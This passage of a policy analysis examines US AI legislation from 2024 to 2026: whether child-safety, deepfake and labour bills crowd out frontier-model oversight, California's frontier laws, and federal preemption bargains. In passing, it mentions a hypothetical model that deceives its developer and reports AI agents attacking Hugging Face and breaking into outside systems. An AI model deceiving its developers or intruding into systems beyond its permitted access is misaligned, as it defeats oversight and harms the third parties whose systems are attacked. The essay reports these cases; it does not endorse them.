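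An American order also could not remove comparable tools from the rest of the world. On 16 June, four days after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model, and the American centre could assess it only after its release. Export rules also generally exempt software that is freely available to the public. RANE warned that restricting American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. The strength of that objection depends on how close the rivals are to matching the restricted model and how much damage that model could do in the meantime.

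Discretion is a more lasting problem. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Conner imagined a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a secret list of trusted partners would make it hard for the public to find out.

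Some of these defects can be fixed. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control based on technical features of dangerous models, so that every developer would know the threshold. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues for a federal statute to replace powers not designed for frontier AI, and notes that the June letter gave Anthropic no due process. Congress could still let the government act quickly by allowing a short emergency order that the government must then justify before a judge.

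A clearer procedure would not by itself widen the range of risks covered. The June order's classified benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developer might never be covered. The export letter would not have stopped an all-American team from running Mythos 5 inside the company. The website incidents of October 2026 did not involve a foreign buyer or a hostile state. The British institute has kept studying this kind of failure with "security" in its name, which suggests that the neglect comes less from the word than from laws and mandates that require an adversary.

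## Legislative bargains: whether narrower measures use up support for frontier oversight

Bullock wants a federal statute on frontier models in place of private letters from the Commerce Department. Congress would have to pass it while also considering bills on children, deepfakes and layoffs, and supporters of frontier oversight disagree about whether those narrower bills hurt their chances. Several times between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in Sacramento and Washington dealt with both kinds of measure within a few weeks. In some cases the White House openly offered child-safety rules in return for limits on state AI laws.

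### Five kinds of political capital

Political capital covers at least five things, which run out in different ways. Votes are not used up, because a legislator can vote for both age checks and frontier testing. But members may be unwilling to anger the same companies twice, and one AI law may be enough to show voters that they have acted. Legislative time is scarcer, because committees hold a limited number of hearings and unfinished bills die when the session ends. Advocates' money and staff are scarce too, since a lobbyist who works on chatbots all summer has no time for model testing. Public attention is limited on any one day but can grow.

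The fifth kind is the freedom of states to legislate. Passing one bill does not use it up, but Congress could remove it through preemption. Frontier oversight depends heavily on this freedom because states have passed frontier laws and Congress has not.

| Resource | Sign of crowding out | Sign of help | Sign of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Officials cite a narrow law as a reason to reject a frontier bill | Sponsors of a narrow law go on to back a frontier bill | Both kinds of bill fail or pass for the same outside reason |
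| Legislative time | A finished frontier bill misses a deadline while narrow bills get hearings | One hearing or package carries both | Frontier bills fail even where time is plentiful |
| Money and staff | Groups move budgets away from frontier work | Groups campaign for both together | Separate donors pay for each |
| Public attention | Interest in frontier risks falls after a narrow law passes | Interest rises | Interest follows accidents and warnings |
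| States' freedom to legislate | Congress pays for narrow laws by overriding state frontier laws | Defenders of narrow state laws defeat preemption | Preemption fails or passes whatever narrow laws exist |

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a group moved money from frontier work to child safety, because lobbying reports usually list the bills a group worked on without dividing its spending among them. The other four resources are better documented.

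### The argument among advocates

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argued against narrow measures in *AI & Child Safety*, soon after the Raine family sued OpenAI. Leicht argues that a tragedy like Adam Raine's death creates a rare opening because it makes an abstract subject urgent before the parties have taken fixed positions. Developers respond by offering age checks and parental controls, partly in the hope that the pressure will fade. In Leicht's view, legislators who accept these measures lose the chance to deal with the broader problem of how very persuasive AI systems should treat anyone who comes to depend on them. Leicht also expects the narrow rules to work badly and to shift blame, since a company could say that its system worked and the child or the parents got around it.

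This argument assumes that once a narrow law relieves the pressure for regulation, the pressure does not return. American privacy law offers some support for that. Congress passed a law protecting young children's data in 1998 but has never passed a general privacy law. In 2026 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that comprehensive privacy legislation was not an immediate priority for senators of either party, and that privacy came up mostly in the debate on children's safety. But general privacy bills also failed because the parties could not agree on whether federal law should override state laws or whether individuals could sue, so the children's law may have had little to do with their failure.

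Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports a different worry from Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He is glad that policymakers care about children but concerned about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal requirements for transparency and audits of frontier companies' safety practices, with risks to children as one part of them. His objection could be right even if child-safety laws never lose a frontier bill any votes, because many unrelated rules may still leave gaps in what they require of a company.

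Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer that concern for children had brought safety into AI policy discussions, which had mostly been about winning a race against China. Weiss compared chatbots to car seats, which manufacturers must test before sale, and preferred the original version of California's AB 1064 because it required safety audits. Weiss thought the same habit of testing could help with dangers such as weapons development. But Weiss also strongly supports age checks, which would do nothing about those dangers, so what child-safety groups want only partly overlaps with frontier oversight.

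Weiss and Leicht disagree largely about whether support for one measure can be transferred to another. Weiss's claim is about the agenda, and a subject can stay on the agenda for years without producing a law. Leicht predicts that interest will fall after officials have given the public something. The episodes since 2024 test both claims, though none very cleanly.

### SB 1047 and the bills Newsom signed

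In September 2024 Governor Newsom signed California's election-deepfake bills and its watermarking law, SB 942. Then, on 29 September, he vetoed SB 1047, the first major frontier AI bill to reach a governor. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have allowed civil penalties if a model caused harm, as Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium* notes.

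The narrower AI bills did not use up the votes or time SB 1047 needed in the legislature, which passed it as well, and signing them did not limit how many more bills Newsom could sign. The timing still looks like crowding out, because his office announced the veto of SB 1047 in a statement saying he had signed 17 AI bills in the previous 30 days. A governor with that record could reject one more AI bill without seeming to neglect the subject.

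Newsom said he objected to the bill because it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security. Large technology companies and several members of Congress from California had also campaigned against it. Either his objection or this opposition is enough to explain the veto without the 17 bills, which at most made it politically easier for him.

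Governor Newsom's decisions in 2025 suggest that he cared more about how much a bill required of companies than about how narrow it was. He vetoed AB 1064 and the SB 7 labour bill, which were narrow but strict, and signed a frontier law that required much less than SB 1047.

### The moratorium vote of July 2025

In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders tried to pass a provision in the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Reason Foundation judged that it would probably have barred a new version of SB 1047. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the provision, so states could still pass frontier laws, and some later did.

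Many of the people who defeated the moratorium were protecting narrower laws. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, first thought the moratorium would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Arkansas's Republican governor and 16 other governors wrote that they could not support taking away states' power to protect their citizens. The opposition also included union leaders, religious conservatives, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon.

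The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the provision. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported before the vote that most of the 47 Democrats seemed ready to oppose it. If all of them did, four Republicans would be enough to remove it, and Woolf names four who turned against it: Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Ron Johnson and Marsha Blackburn. Once the provision was certain to lose, nearly everyone else voted to remove it, including its champion, Ted Cruz. The outcome therefore depended on a handful of votes, and concern about child safety may well have won some of them.

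Blackburn first negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses, according to Andrews, writing for IAPP. After Bannon and others objected, she withdrew from the compromise and sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. A senator who cared only about the exempted laws might have accepted the compromise, so her withdrawal may mean that she had wider concerns. But an exempt law could apply to AI only if it did so "without undue or disproportionate burden", and she may simply have doubted that the exceptions would protect the laws she wanted.

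Opponents of the provision also had other motives. It threatened states' access to federal broadband money, and in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Maria Cantwell accused Cruz of holding $42 billion of it "hostage". Many Republicans objected to federal bans on state laws, whatever the subject. We therefore cannot say that child-safety advocates saved state frontier laws by themselves. But they worked against a provision that would have blocked those laws, which is better evidence that they helped than a general rise in concern about AI.

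Leicht accepts that the coalition was effective but doubts that it can do more than block measures its members oppose. A ten-year ban threatened the laws each member cared about most, so it was easy for them to unite against it. A union has much less reason to campaign for model testing when it could ask for a law on layoffs instead.

Blackburn said at the time that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Her unmet demand for a child-safety law therefore helped protect frontier laws. If Congress met that demand, she might no longer oppose preemption, which would be a further problem for frontier advocates.

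### SB 53 and SB 243

Newsom signed SB 53, California's next frontier law, on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Senate vote. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, he had asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener built SB 53 largely around their report. The new bill dropped SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and for developers to be able to shut a model down. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, and vetoed AB 1064.

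California's legislature passed the frontier law and the chatbot law in one session without a struggle, which suggests that one AI law does not take the place of another. Newsom signed the frontier law first, so his approval of the chatbot law cannot have displaced it. California was also still willing to regulate frontier models a year after its 2024 laws on deepfakes and watermarks.

The episode offers less evidence on whether the child-safety bill made SB 53 more likely. SB 53 had its own author, was prepared separately, and was mild enough for its old opponents to tolerate. Leicht wrote that the camp favouring faster development had "ultimately shrugged and accepted" it. Industry's acceptance of a weaker bill explains the signing at least as well as public concern about chatbots does.

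Crowding out could also weaken a bill without stopping it from passing, but lobbying against costly duties explains why both Wiener's bill and SB 243 lost their audits that year. Legislators busy with chatbots perhaps gave up Wiener's audits more easily, but attention to child safety can hardly have caused the cut to SB 243, which was itself a child-safety bill.

### Child safety as the price of preemption

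After the Senate vote, supporters of preemption stopped asking for it with nothing in return. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Limit on state laws | For child safety | For frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for five years | Exception for state laws | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions, plus a request that Congress preempt | State laws exempt from the requested preemption | No federal safety duties |
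| White House framework, March 2026 | Broad preemption | New federal duties | Nothing |
| Blackburn package, June 2026 | Three years, or only the subjects in the package | KOSA and age verification | Nothing |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Not its main subject | Federal duties for large developers |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Text not public | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models |

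The executive order followed another failed attempt in Congress to preempt state AI laws. In November 2025 Trump asked for preemption in the annual defence bill or a separate one. Republican leaders persuaded him to hold back a draft order while they looked for a bill that could include preemption, but then left it out of the defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the one Trump signed in December directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and his advisers to draft a preemption proposal for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws in place.

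The March 2026 framework went further and called for Congress to require age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm for children, but it called for no new AI regulator and included nothing on catastrophic risks. It appeared two days after Blackburn released a draft bill that included reporting duties for frontier developers. Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* interpreted the framework as an attempt to split the coalition that had defeated the moratorium, by giving Republican voters what they cared about most.

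If that reading is right, the White House meant to crowd out frontier oversight by satisfying the part of the coalition with the most public support and leaving the rest without allies. Yet the administration already opposed new frontier rules, so it is hard to argue that child safety displaced them. The administration may have chosen child safety and energy bills simply because voters ask about them before an election.

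In June 2026 the White House tried to turn this approach into a trade. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that officials met conservative family groups, an organisation for victims of sexual violence and, separately, companies reportedly including Apple, Google and Meta. Blackburn led the negotiations. Her side wanted KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal property right in their own voice and likeness.

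Reports differed on how much authority the states would lose. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) described a three-year block on state AI regulation. But *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) reported that Blackburn's office spoke of "subject-matter" preemption, which would stop states only from regulating the topics in the package. A general three-year block would have suspended SB 53 without replacing it, while preemption limited to children's safety and digital likenesses would probably have left it in force. Whether the trade would have used up frontier advocates' most valuable resource therefore depended on a clause that was never made public.

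Neither version became law, and the two halves of the bargain were soon separated. On 29 June the House passed its own children's package, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117, under a fast procedure that required two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes. The committee's leaders had changed the bill to let states pass stricter laws in order to win Democratic support, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). This was nearly the opposite of what the White House wanted. Blackburn opposed the House bill as too weak.

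Over the summer, Cruz told Trump in the Oval Office that the larger package had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico. On 30 September, Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the NO FAKES Act quickly, citing free speech. Charles (2026) reported on 5 October in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation* that Paul had stopped KOSA in the same way.

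The failure has several explanations unrelated to frontier models. Blackburn and Cruz had distrusted each other since the moratorium fight, the two chambers wanted different duties for platforms, and free-speech groups disliked nearly every bill in the package. Loesel described the proposed trade as free expression for free markets. We therefore cannot infer from the episode whether Congress would trade away state frontier laws for a child-safety law. But a president and a leading senator were willing to negotiate over a version of that trade in which frontier advocates would have received nothing.

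### September 2026 in Sacramento and Washington

California again passed narrow and frontier AI laws together in 2026, when Newsom announced 35 bills in three weeks, starting with the frontier measures. On 9 September he announced SB 813 and AB 1405. According to IAPP, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The next day he announced 13 child-safety bills, including SB 1119 and its audits. Seven data-centre laws followed on 21 September and 13 more AI bills on 30 September, including the No Robo Bosses Act, according to Lau and colleagues.

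Leicht feared that narrow fixes would displace a more ambitious approach, and in the child-safety essay suggested private regulators licensed and supervised by the state. SB 813 is fairly close to that idea, and it became law alongside the age rules and parental controls Leicht had warned about. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 813 and the No Robo Bosses Act, so at least one senator's office worked on both broader oversight and a narrower measure. The auditor register might even be useful for both.

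Still, child-safety laws may not have helped SB 813 pass. One party controls California's government, and Newsom was choosing the last bills he would sign before leaving office. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which gave legislators a direct reason to want frontier models checked. A certification scheme is also easier for companies to accept than a power to stop releases.

US senators blocked two AI safety bills in the same month. John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought only this kind of AI bill could pass soon. Rand Paul blocked the bill, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026). On 29 September, Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security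 Act.

Both sponsors had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a formal vote if no senator objects. This takes little floor time, so a crowded calendar cannot explain these defeats. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. Narrow AI bills fared no better than the safety bills. Paul blocked both the kill switch and KOSA, and Cruz blocked both Warner's bill and the NO FAKES Act, which its co-sponsor Chris Coons called the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

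That pattern fits the third column of signs in the earlier table best. The two kinds of bill faced the same objectors and the same procedure. However, a narrow law can give its author something to cite while he blocks other bills. When Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act, he pointed out that his own law against sexual deepfakes was the only major AI bill this Congress had enacted, an argument slightly similar to Newsom's 2024 statement.

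That law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, also provides some evidence for the opposite view. It passed the House by 409 to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, Biometric Update reported. Cruz wrote it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and by September 2026 the two were negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the majority leader, John Thune. Working together on deepfakes may have made that easier. However, Thune and Klobuchar were interested in AI legislation before the deepfake law. They had moved a bill on AI accountability through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

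Semafor described the Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by late September and that Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the text. They had disagreed for weeks about how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Because the bill was still unfinished, the delay did not begin with a lack of committee time, although it may have let the committee turn to other business.

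Roll Call's account of that month gives other reasons for the deadlock. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves, and the Senate's second-ranking Republican mentioned a tight timetable and other priorities, without naming child safety. With the president opposed and neither party united behind a plan, frontier legislation would probably have stalled even without a bill on chatbots and children.

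Two bills from Hawley and Blumenthal advanced at different speeds, which looks more like crowding out, but the bills never competed for one committee's time. The senators introduced their bill on testing frontier models, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), about a month before the narrower GUARD Act. They were still pressing for a vote on it more than four months after the GUARD Act had cleared the Judiciary Committee, where Hawley sits. The testing bill had gone to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Cruz, was working on a frontier bill of his own.

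Public attention did not follow Leicht's prediction either. After two years of laws on deepfakes and chatbots, concern about losing control of AI was higher in September 2026 than before. Lau and colleagues link this to new disclosures of AI agents breaking into outside systems and to an Anthropic researcher's public resignation. These events seem to have affected public attention far more than any law did. Years of debate about children may have made people readier to believe the warnings, as Weiss's argument would suggest, but the sequence of events is not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the incidents.

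### Trading preemption for frontier rules

About a week after the child-safety essay, Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* proposed a bargain that would instead benefit AI safety advocates. Congress would override a fairly broad set of state AI laws and in return pass strong, narrow rules on frontier models. Leicht argued that writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough, and that safety advocates should get at least light testing before release or some regulation of the developers as companies.

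The argument rests on Leicht's forecast that voters' worries about jobs and children would dominate AI politics, leaving both safety advocates and those who want faster development with little influence. Each side should therefore settle while it still had some. Settling was more urgent because technology companies and investors had, by Woolf's account, pledged $200 million to two political action committees. Leicht thought even the threat of attack advertisements could persuade congressional offices to stop talking to frontier-safety groups, though it would work less well against child-safety groups because voters care about their cause. For similar reasons, Leicht expected negotiators to cut any frontier clause attached to a popular child-safety bill.

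The failure of Utah's HB 286 fits this expectation, since the White House opposed the bill even though its sponsor emphasized children. Leicht's forecast about attention has held up less well. Leicht doubted that accidents or campaigns would do much for frontier safety, but by September 2026 the subject was prominent enough for the president to denounce it. No federal law on frontier AI had passed by then, so the prediction about legislation still stood.

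Two federal drafts resemble the bargain. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and block state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained in June that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan has said the bill should "just be the start". The Senate negotiators' draft offered more federal oversight. It would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

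Frontier advocates would give up a lot, because the state laws they support are the most exposed to preemption, whereas nearly every preemption proposal since 2025 has protected child-safety laws in some way. A three-year pause is shorter than the ten years senators rejected, but developers may release several generations of models in that time. If the federal agency were slow or unwilling to act during the pause, California could not step in. Cantwell opposed preemption for this reason, saying she would not accept it in exchange for a weak federal standard.

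The deal could also damage the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Leicht conceded this risk and recommended that safety groups negotiate quietly until a law was within reach. Secrecy might protect those groups if the talks failed, but if the talks succeeded, child-safety groups and unions would learn that their allies had privately offered to give up some state laws, and they might not help next time.

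Narrower state laws could strengthen Congress's position in this bargain, a point neither side of the advocates' debate stresses. Companies want preemption largely because complying with many different state laws is expensive. Each new law on chatbots, hiring or deepfakes therefore makes preemption more valuable to them, so Congress could demand more in exchange for it. In that sense narrower measures add to political capital, but frontier advocates do not control most of it. If companies can get preemption by accepting KOSA, they have little reason to accept model testing as well.

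Leicht also thought that a deal would become less likely after the 2026 midterms, as party politics took over. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more hopeful and suggests that the Democratic victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, even if the patchwork of state laws remains. A partisan bill would still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Preemption is one of the few things Democrats could offer in exchange that the White House has repeatedly asked for.
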